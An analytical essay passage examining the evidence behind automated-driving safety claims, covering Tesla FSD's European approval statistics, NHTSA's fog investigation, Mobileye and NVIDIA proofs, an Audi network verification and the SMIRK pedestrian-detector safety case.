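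Tesla warns that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, lighting, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and if they switch it off in heavy rain or before an awkward junction, the miles driven on FSD will be easier than those driven manually. Comparing similar roads removes only part of this bias, so Tesla calls the results "observational associations" rather than causal estimates. Driver intervention also makes it harder to draw conclusions about perception. If the network misses a pedestrian but the driver brakes in time, there is no collision to count. A crash counts as manual if the driver took over more than five seconds before it.

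Because collisions are rare, Tesla also counts milder events that tend to accompany danger, such as hard braking, sharp cornering and activations of automatic emergency braking. In North America, emergency braking activates 73% to 84% less often per mile with FSD than in manual driving. For Europe, Tesla's summary gives a reduction of 77% to 97%, but its detailed results show a reduction of about 70% on urban collector roads and none on local roads. On local roads, FSD had 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, or 683 per million miles, against 654 for manual driving. Tesla acknowledges this result and points out, fairly, that the sample is small.

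Emergency-braking counts are limited as evidence about perception because the brakes activate only if the car detects something to brake for. A pedestrian the car never detects adds nothing to the count. A low rate could therefore mean that FSD avoids danger or, in principle, that the car fails to detect some of it. The collision data make the second explanation unlikely in general, but they can't rule it out for a rare kind of object.

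The lane-change study has a better control group than most, because all the cars have the same hardware and all their owners have enabled FSD. Tesla recorded eight minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD, and 528 in 106 million without it. In another study, the car's driver-monitoring system recorded signs of fatigue a third as often per highway mile with FSD as without it. These results support the exemptions on manoeuvres and attention, but they don't measure how well the network recognises what is on the road.

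The speed study comes closer to describing a perception error. Tesla examined 680 cases in which a European test car exceeded the speed limit it had determined. The car was going faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic in only 12 of them. Tesla presents the feature partly as a correction for "incorrect speed limit determination". FSD therefore sometimes gets the limit wrong, but the study doesn't give an error rate. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the permitted margin over the limit from 50% to 10%.

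### A million European miles without a collision

Tesla's trained operators drove 993,940 miles with FSD in Europe, and Tesla reports no major or minor collision due to its performance. How much does a zero over that distance tell us? Suppose collisions occur independently at a constant rate of λ per million miles. The chance of seeing none in 0.994 million miles is e^(−0.994λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

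*e^(−0.994λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / 0.994 ≈ 3.0 collisions per million miles.*

Any rate below 3.0 is therefore compatible with the European result at this level of confidence. Tesla's tables use a slightly more cautious convention, which would put the bound at 3.7. Manual drivers of European Teslas with active safety features have between 0.117 and 0.619 major collisions per million miles, depending on the road. The 3.0 bound is about five times the highest of these rates and 26 times the lowest. On its own, the European result can't show that FSD is as safe as those drivers, let alone safer.

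At their usual collision rates, ordinary European Tesla drivers would be expected to have about 0.25 major collisions on the same mix of roads, with a 78% chance of having none. Including minor collisions raises the expected total to about one, which still leaves a 35% chance of none. Tesla's operators also drove nearly two million European miles manually to collect training data, and they had no collisions either. FSD would have to drive about 12 million miles without a major collision to bring the upper bound for such collisions down to the manual average of 0.25.

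The North American data cover 1.9 billion miles, so chance is no longer the main problem. The highway rate of 0.118, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.099 to 0.139. The American record makes the high end of the European range unlikely, because three major collisions per million miles would be five times the system's rate on the class of American road where it does worst.

It is less useful for the comparison with European drivers, where FSD's advantage ranges from zero to 43%. Differences in roads, traffic or software could easily be that large. RDW stresses that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable one-to-one.

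Dutch customers have since added to the European mileage. In June 2026 RDW reported in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (roughly 15 million miles) with FSD "without any relevant incidents". If that meant no major collisions of any kind, the upper bound on their rate would fall to 0.2 per million miles, which would be real evidence that FSD with a driver does at least as well as manual driving. But RDW doesn't define "relevant", and it may have left out crashes caused by other road users, which Tesla's manual rates include.

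### The same six routes, 611 times

Tesla's most direct test of FSD's behaviour on European streets used one fixed route in each of six cities: Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. The routes are about 28 to 57 km long and have many roundabouts, trams, cycle lanes and narrow streets. Between June and November 2025, cars completed 611 runs with a trained safety driver. Tesla states that it had not trained FSD on these routes.

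Each encounter with a listed road element, such as a crosswalk or traffic light, counts as one test. FSD passes if the safety driver does not intervene, and fails if the driver has to take over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. There were more than 230,000 tests, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of them. A selection of the results shows how much the pass rate varied:

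| Road element | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to trams | 1,181 | 0 | 100.00% |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 161 | 99.66% |
| Intersections | 73,230 | 572 | 99.22% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 98.94% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 97.51% |
| Highway exits | 861 | 51 | 94.08% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 92.94% |
| Bus lanes to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 92.85% |

The 24 categories total 2,267 failures, or about 1% of tests. The runs covered roughly 22,900 km, so there was a failure about every 10 km. The number of interventions may be lower, because one mistake could count as a failure for both an intersection and its traffic light, or higher, because Tesla ignored interventions outside the listed elements. The routes are meant to be hard, so a driver on an ordinary commute should expect fewer. Even so, a system that passes 99% of tests could need several interventions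 in an hour-long drive.

The figures don't measure the accuracy of perception. FSD passed 2,516 of its 2,707 stop-sign tests. In the other 191, it may have missed the sign, or detected it and failed to stop properly. A pass doesn't prove that perception worked either, because a car that ignored traffic lights would pass at every green one, and a car that couldn't detect pedestrians would pass at an empty crosswalk. Tesla doesn't break down the crosswalk tests by whether anyone was crossing.

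The stop-sign sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 2,707 tests, an average of four or five per run, probably come from a few dozen signs that the cars passed repeatedly. Tesla's confidence intervals treat every test as independent. They are also narrower than the exact method that Tesla names would produce. For two passes out of two, that method gives a lower limit of 16%, but the dashboard shows 34%, which comes from a less cautious formula. The difference hardly matters for 34,000 traffic lights, but it does for the rarer situations.

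Unlike the fleet studies' results, the fixed-route results are broken down by weather and time of day. FSD passed 98.0% of 3,312 traffic-light tests in rain, slightly above its overall rate. This is mildly reassuring about rain, but it doesn't show how FSD performs in fog or when the sun shines straight into a camera.

### What the Dutch regulator checked

Over more than 18 months, RDW tested FSD for over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and sometimes in extreme weather, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its data experts independently reviewed the company's statistical analysis. The collision study stops at October 2025 because Tesla froze the data for a joint audit with RDW that lasted several months.

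Tesla contributed a separate set of tests, including more than 4,500 on closed tracks and 13,000 ride-alongs, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*. The application covered more than 400 regulatory requirements.

In explaining its decision, RDW puts more weight on the driver than on the network. In April it said that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it was saying "at least as safe as" other systems, still because of driver monitoring. RDW also says it compared recent Teslas without FSD against FSD test cars in Europe, using 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) of FSD driving. As the calculation above shows, this is far too little for a useful comparison of major collisions, so the comparison must depend mainly on milder events and test results.

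Outsiders can't check most of this work. RDW says it can't always provide details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. Tesla asked for its safety file to remain sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). According to the dashboard, the submission also includes annexes on driver monitoring and driver education. RDW may have seen detailed evidence about perception in the confidential material, but it doesn't mention any such evidence, or any formal verification of the network, in its public account.

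ETSC objects to this secrecy. It argues in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that correct use of FSD contributes positively to road safety. That is slightly overstated, since the dashboard is public and does contain evidence. ETSC has a stronger case when it says that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. Tesla tries to show such a benefit by comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking, but the data are Tesla's own and don't control for when people choose to use FSD.

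By 12 June 2026, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval, according to *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)” – Questions to Answer Before Recognising the Provisional Approval* (ETSC, 2026). EVMagz reported that regulators in the Nordic countries, including Denmark, had expressed reservations about the system's name, speeding and icy roads. Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval across the EU in October, and Tesla offered to change the name, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

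Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of member states endorsing the system to 12 of 27, three short of the number needed, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The EU committee responsible has discussed the file twice without voting. A vote has now appeared on a draft agenda for the first time, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also describes a vote on 15 December as possible.

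RDW can still investigate further or impose measures in response to what happens in the meantime, and it has increased Tesla's mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month. This oversight is much closer to Waymo's field monitoring than to proof before release.

### Fog, glare and the American investigation

Tesla's user manual warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can "significantly degrade performance". A Level 2 system with such limits can still be safe if the driver knows when they apply. FSD's degradation detection system is therefore supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. It resembles the monitors that researchers recommend for detecting when a car is leaving its ODD.

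NHTSA is investigating whether this software works. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect a degraded state in poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. It has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reported that investigators were also examining six more that could be related.

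This investigation deals with perception more directly than anything in the European dashboard. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object and the greatest distance at which it can classify one, both in clear conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

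For the warning software, NHTSA asks for counts of correct alerts, false alarms, correct silences and missed cases, and for the threshold that triggers an alert. A lower threshold detects more fog but also produces more false alarms, which can cause needless braking and teach drivers to ignore the warning. NHTSA therefore asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false alarms led to more missed cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

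NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla moved to a vision-only system in 2021, and NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The letter gives the document's title but not its contents. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The company can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential, so the public may never see the detection distances.

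Formal verification could address a narrower version of NHTSA's question. It would mean defining a set of inputs, such as one road scene at every fog density between two limits, and trying to prove that the software raises an alert for all of them. Researchers have worked on similar proofs for a network that steers in fog. NHTSA instead asks for measured distances and error counts, which are easier to produce.

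In its letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In reply to a post claiming that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote from its company account that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Read literally, these claims don't contradict the manual, because a car can keep driving while its performance is degraded. But a customer who believed them would have little reason to expect the system to fail in fog.

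### Relying on an attentive driver

Tesla responds to many of these concerns by saying that FSD was never meant to work alone. In the dashboard, it argues that judging FSD only by how well it performs manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization" of the design, which also depends on driver monitoring, education and warnings. This is reasonable for a Level 2 system, but it means that Tesla's case depends on how attentive the driver is.

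Musk has not always encouraged drivers to pay that attention. According to NHTSA's letter, when a user asked about texting while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Popa reports that in September 2026 a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel. Federal records show three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was reportedly engaged (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). That doesn't establish that either system caused the crashes, and redactions limit what outsiders can learn.

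The European file cannot serve as a safety case for Tesla's driverless robotaxis because of the same dependence on the driver. On the fixed routes, a trained person dealt with all 2,267 failures. A robotaxi would have to avoid those failures or recover from them by itself. The fleet's collision rates have the same limitation, because alert drivers helped to prevent some crashes. A safety case for the driverless service would need results from cars with nobody ready to take over, and an argument about what happens when perception fails.

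Musk's public claims for the unsupervised system are much broader than the European evidence. The day before the Dutch approval, he wrote that version 15 of FSD would "far exceed human levels of safety", even when unsupervised and in complex situations. He had described versions 12 and 14 in similar terms, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). The version 15 claim includes no measure or method that anyone could check.

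Musk also said that version 15 uses a model with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. More parameters generally make a network harder to verify formally, though they may well improve the system's driving. Tesla's advertisement for a formal verification engineer, mentioned earlier, concerned its AI chips rather than its networks.

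## Mobileye, NVIDIA, Audi and others: where formal methods have been applied

Some companies have published mathematical proofs about automated driving, which Waymo's safety papers and Tesla's European file do not contain. Mobileye and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for self-driving cars, have proved properties of the rules a car follows once it knows where everything is. NVIDIA also uses proofs for conventional software. Audi's case comes closest to perception, because researchers analysed one of its neural networks directly. Each proof takes something for granted:

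| Developer | What the proof covers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Safe distances and responses to danger | The car has perceived other road users correctly |
| NVIDIA | A collision-avoidance layer | Perception errors stay within design margins |
| NVIDIA | Operating-system and firmware code | The stated properties are the right ones |
| Audi | The last layers of a network that chooses a waypoint | A second network recognises the road condition, and internal values stay in a recorded range |

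### Mobileye's safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's mathematical model of careful driving, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They started from the problem that rare accidents take enormous distances to measure, as Tesla's European mileage illustrates. They wanted at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they assumed. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

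RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision. It gives mathematical form to five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it.

For the first rule, the worst case is that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind needs time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The smallest safe gap between them is

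*d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while responding and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

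- While responding, the rear car covers 10 m, plus 0.25 m because it is speeding up.
- It is now doing 21 m/s and needs another 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m.

The safe gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d. Within ρ seconds, the rear car must then start braking by at least b and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. When the danger begins, the gap has only just reached d, which is defined to leave enough room for the rear car to respond this way without a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. If the car has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must remain stopped.

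*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that no collisions occur in a model of RSS for motion along the road. The researchers built the model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They also translated it into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so that they could look for disagreements between the model and simulated cars.

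The guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap in the example grows to 45.4 m, and a car following at 40.4 m could hit it. Assuming unlimited braking would cover every case, but the car would then have to treat everything ahead as stationary and keep 65.4 m away, which is too far for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. That seems right to me in principle, though the guarantee would then depend on how well regulators estimate how hard people brake.

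### When the car ahead is missing from the picture

Both the gap and the front car's speed come from perception. If the perception network misses the car ahead, RSS has no gap to compare with d. Even a late detection can cause a collision. In the example above, suppose the rear car is exactly 40.4 m behind, but perception loses the front car for one second just as it brakes. The rear car continues at 20 m/s for 1.5 s in total, then brakes at 4 m/s². It hits the stationary car at about 39 km/h, even though its software applied the formula correctly to everything it had detected. Waymo's trajectory checks also depend on perception in this way.

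RSS does allow for people the sensors can't see, such as a child behind a parked car. It limits the car's speed in case someone is there, within reasonable bounds on how fast that person might emerge. But this rule applies where something blocks the line of sight. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view, RSS treats the road as empty and doesn't slow the car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a sensing mistake can defeat their guarantee. Their answer is to build several sensing subsystems on different technologies. Suppose three subsystems each judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. It then overlooks a danger only if at least two of them do. If each overlooks one with probability at most p per hour, then

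*P(overlooked danger) ≤ 3cp²*

because there are three possible pairs. The factor c allows for subsystems failing together more often than chance would predict, and equals 1 if their failures are independent. False alarms can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Including them doubles the bound to 6cp².

If c equals 1, each subsystem could make each kind of mistake about once every 77,000 hours, and the whole system would still make only one dangerous mistake per billion hours. Engineers can test each subsystem against that rate with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, far less than a billion.

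The weak point is c. If c is 100, meaning two subsystems fail together 100 times as often as chance predicts, each must be ten times more reliable to meet the same target. It is hardly possible to measure c directly, because with independent failures at these rates, any given pair would fail together about once in six billion hours. Mobileye therefore has to argue for independence from how the sensors work. Radar copes well with bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have roughly the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but in the paper Mobileye expects a camera to miss objects and lidar to report objects that aren't there. The argument is plausible for weather but less convincing for something like a person lying on the road, whose shape may be unusual for every sensor at once.

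Mobileye now describes two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel builds its own full model of the surroundings, and the company has built a development vehicle that can drive on either channel alone. Mobileye says tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first. Driving on each channel separately shows that each can handle ordinary traffic without the other, but it does not show that they fail at different times.

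When the channels are combined, a car will often brake needlessly if any single sensor can trigger the brakes. With three sensors, this rule would triple the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, an account of a talk at the 2025 CES trade show. Mobileye's alternative, Primary–Guardian–Fallback, is meant to ensure that the system fails only if at least two subsystems fail.

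Mobileye openly holds perception and driving decisions to different standards. It aims for zero failures of driving policy, relying on the RSS proof, but judges perception by the mean time between failures. It counts a perception error as a failure only if the error inevitably leads to a crash. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the whole system's failure rate to be at least as good as human statistics, and adds that the system should eliminate unreasonable risk. Neither requirement involves a proof about a perception network.

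The 2017 paper precisely defines good perception, though for comfort rather than safety. Perception is good if the car's decision is nearly as good as it would have been with perfect information. This is better than measuring errors in metres. For example, if a stationary vehicle is 150 m ahead, placing it 5 m too far to one side is an error of only about 3%, but it can move the vehicle out of the car's lane. A car travelling at 30 m/s would then carry on instead of braking at 3 m/s². The definition allows a small probability of failure over recorded driving data, so engineers would check it with statistics rather than a proof.

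### NVIDIA's proofs and its test targets

NVIDIA's counterpart to RSS is the Safety Force Field, which supervises the main planning system. Ng explains in *DRIVE Labs* that it simulates a "safety procedure", such as braking to a stop, for every perceived road user and calculates the volume of space and time each would occupy. If two of these volumes overlap, there is a risk of collision. The software can then override the planner with the least disruptive combination of braking and steering that is at least as safe as the procedure.

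NVIDIA's Safety Force Field considers steering and braking together, so it can approve a lane change in dense traffic that would look unsafe if it considered each direction separately. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes the guarantees as mathematically proven. Ng states that they require all road users to comply, and both perception and vehicle control to stay "within expected design margins". Such margins can cover a position error of, say, half a metre, but not a failure to detect a pedestrian. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* likewise lists perceived obstacles among the module's inputs.

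NVIDIA applies formal verification, in the strict sense of proving properties of code, to software written in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language. SPARK's tools can prove, without running the program, that it never reads past the end of a block of memory or uses a variable before setting it. Engineers can also specify what a function should do and prove that the code does it. *Investing in SPARK*, a paper by the tools' supplier, AdaCore, reports that NVIDIA chose Ada and SPARK for some of its most critical software components, including parts of its DriveOS operating system, and that it uses SPARK for firmware security.

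In a June 2025 Business Wire release, the two companies announced that they had published a reference process for this work. It targets the most demanding level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. NVIDIA limits the process to software units written entirely in Ada, and notes that the document doesn't necessarily represent its current internal practice. Proofs of this kind can stop a corrupted image from crashing the computer but, like proofs about chips, they don't show what a neural network will recognise in the image.

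For perception, NVIDIA relies on testing and redundancy. In its safety report, NVIDIA says it validates network models on independent test data and retests them as it trains them on new data. It uses more than 20 neural networks at once, several kinds of sensor, and tracking over multiple frames. The stated aim is a vehicle that "rarely fails to detect a pedestrian in its path".

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, a newer paper by Topan, Anand and colleagues, aims for "statistical guarantees" and gives illustrative targets for what "rare enough" might mean. One target, for a Level 4 vehicle, is that camera errors relevant to lane changes occur no more than once in 10,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without an error, by the same arithmetic as for Tesla's European mileage. The framework's overall benchmark is no more than one fatality every 10 million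 to 100 million hours, so other sensors and later stages would have to prevent nearly all such camera errors from ending in a death.

This framework uses formal methods in one place. Some of its analysis tools use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the future states a moving system can reach, to identify the obstacles that matter for safety. With these tools, engineers can disregard the network's failure to detect a parked car on the far side of a barrier and concentrate on the cyclist ahead. They still have to find out from data how often the network makes the errors that matter.

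In a June 2026 post, NVIDIA lists "AI that operates within verifiable guardrails" among the requirements for robotaxis. The guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking, that NVIDIA says it has designed to stay within defined bounds. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. This is a sensible design because rules are easier to analyse than a large network, but the guardrail layer still depends on its own perception of the surroundings.

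### The Audi network

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, a 2020 conference paper by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, deals with a neural network itself. Audi developed the network, which takes camera images and computes the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow. It was a standby for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. It is an end-to-end network because it goes straight from images to a path, although the paper calls the approach "direct perception". One of the researchers worked at Audi, and the "Audi Verifiable AI" project helped to fund the work.

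They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends sharply to the right, the network never suggests steering sharply to the left". The steering condition is easy to specify because it concerns a few output numbers, but nobody can write a formula for all the images that show a road bending to the right. The network was also far too large to analyse starting from the input pixels.

They dealt with the first problem by training a second, small network, the characterizer. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and the characterizer learns to reproduce those labels. Its input is the values at a layer near the Audi network's output, where the network has already condensed the image into a short list of numbers.

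This also makes the proof smaller, because the verifier can ignore the early layers. It only has to search for a list of numbers at that layer for which the characterizer outputs "bends right" and the remaining layers output a sharp left. If no such list exists, no image can produce that combination.

Allowing every possible list of internal values is too cautious because it includes values that no real road would produce. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway through the network and recorded the range of each internal value. If one value had varied between −0.1 and 0.6, the proof considered only that range. Sometimes they also had to record how much neighbouring values differed. When two values always rise and fall together, most of the combinations allowed by their separate ranges, such as one high and the other low, don't occur in real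 examples.

The resulting proof applies only while the internal values stay inside the recorded region, so software in the car has to monitor them and raise a warning when they leave it. The paper doesn't say how often that would happen on other roads, and the monitor would be useless if it warned constantly. The paper also doesn't say what the car should do after a warning, and even rare warnings would require a safe fallback.

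With this method, the researchers proved that the network could not suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it would never suggest going straight, which is a much more likely mistake, and they suspected a limitation of the network itself. For other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lane, the characterizers they trained were little better than chance. They attributed this to the network discarding information it doesn't need for its output, so the late layers may no longer contain any trace of the other vehicles.

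The successful proof also doesn't cover images in which the characterizer fails to recognise a right-hand bend. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and offer a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, provided that the training examples the characterizer misses are themselves safe. Because γ is a share of all images, the proof can omit a much larger share of the bends. If 5% of images show right-hand bends and γ is 1%, the guarantee is 99%, but the proof omits one bend in five.

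The proof also does not establish local robustness. A slight change to the image could alter the early layers' output enough for the characterizer to stop detecting a bend, and the property would then hold trivially even if the car steered the wrong way. Still, the result is more informative than most of what the industry has published, because it concerns a carmaker's own network, and Cheng and colleagues name the properties and admit a failure. They call their evaluation preliminary and report no use of the proof or the monitor in cars on sale.

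### A benchmark for detection and segmentation

Most early verification work dealt with networks that assign one label to a whole image. A car's perception network has to do more, such as drawing a box around each pedestrian (object detection) or labelling every pixel as road, kerb or vehicle (semantic segmentation). *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild* (Luo, Ma and Han, 2023), presented at a workshop on formal verification of machine learning, proposed robustness benchmarks for both tasks.

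For object detection, the three researchers added disturbances confined to a patch of the image, the kind of input set needed to model a defaced stop sign. A benchmark gives researchers a shared set of problems but doesn't show that anyone has solved them for a network in a car. The workshop's listing doesn't include the three researchers' employers, so their work can't be counted as evidence of a carmaker's practice.

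## SMIRK: a published safety case for a pedestrian detector

Companies rarely publish a perception safety case together with its evidence, but a Swedish research project has. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the safety argument for the pedestrian-recognition part of an emergency-braking system. Unlike Waymo, Borg and colleagues give the numerical targets, along with the test results and the reasoning that connects them. They also released the code and 185 GB of images, so outsiders can check the work.

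SMIRK runs only in a simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. It is a Level 1 system, meaning it helps with one part of driving, in this case braking, while a human does the rest. The developers came from the research institute RISE, Lund University and four Swedish engineering companies.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

Radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the software sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. YOLOv5s is an open-source detector with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. A monitor then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a few simple rules reject absurd results such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

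The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared error in the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and leaves the braking to the driver. The monitor proved unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away.

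The team deliberately kept SMIRK's ODD tiny. It covers driving at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, the safety case contains 34 documents and other items of evidence.

### The six stages of AMLAS

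The list of 34 comes from AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template argument, a diagram in which a broad claim branches into narrower ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. If engineers find a problem in a later stage, they repeat an earlier one.

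| Stage | Claim made for SMIRK | Main supporting documents | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it within the ODD | Descriptions of the system, component and ODD; hazard analysis | Argument |
| 2. Requirements | The detailed requirements capture the intent of the broader ones | Record of a formal inspection | Argument, based on expert review |
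| 3. Data | The images are sufficient for training and testing | Justification of the data requirements; data validation results | Argument and automated checks |
| 4. Training | The team developed the model adequately | Development log; internal test results | Argument and testing |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on images kept out of development | Verification log and results | Testing |
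| 6. Deployment | The component still meets them inside the complete system | Integration test results; log of known errors | Testing and argument |

Nothing in the last column is a mathematical proof. The arguments matter as much as the tests, because a test result is useful only if the requirement was right and the test images were suitable.

In the third stage, the simulator put each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios, varying the figure's speed, direction and position. It also moved five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, across the road to represent objects other than pedestrians. The developers trained the detector on three of the human figures: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. They used two more for their own tests and reserved the last three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, for verification.

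This separation stops the detector from passing by memorising the figures. But it also means the detector and the monitor never saw a child or a construction worker in training, although the team listed both among the pedestrians in the ODD.

### From a missed pedestrian to a test result

One hazard is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian. The safety case gets from there to a number in five steps:

1. In a workshop, the engineers rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver could still brake.
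2. They required SMIRK to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. They therefore required the component to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar puts a collision less than four seconds away.
4. They turned this into measurable limits, including that the component may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m.
5. A separate team tested the component on the verification images and reported a miss rate of 3.2%.

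The four-second limit in the third step is easy to defend. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 m in four seconds, and the researchers checked the limit against braking distances at different speeds.

The fourth step depends much more on judgement, because it replaces "all" with 93%. Borg and colleagues took a related target, 93% accuracy within 80 m, from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and based the 7% limit on an earlier study. They checked the accuracy target in a feasibility analysis and system tests, but they report no calculation deriving either figure from an acceptable number of collisions.

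Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, sketch a better way to set such a limit, using a stop-sign detector as an example. They start from how many signs a careful human driver would miss per 1,000 miles, then consider how many signs the car will encounter and how many images it will get of each. From these they derive a requirement of correct detection in 95% of images within 80 m. Their numbers are only illustrative, but with this method a critic could dispute each assumption separately.

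The 7% limit also applies to individual images, although the hazard concerns people. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, so a single miss may delay detection by only a tenth of a second. But misses tend to follow one another, because whatever makes a person hard to recognise in one image is usually still there in the next. Five misses in a row are therefore more likely than the one in about 600,000 sequences that a 7% miss rate would produce if misses were independent. The monitor makes this worse, because SMIRK keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it. A single mistake can therefore prevent braking for the whole encounter.

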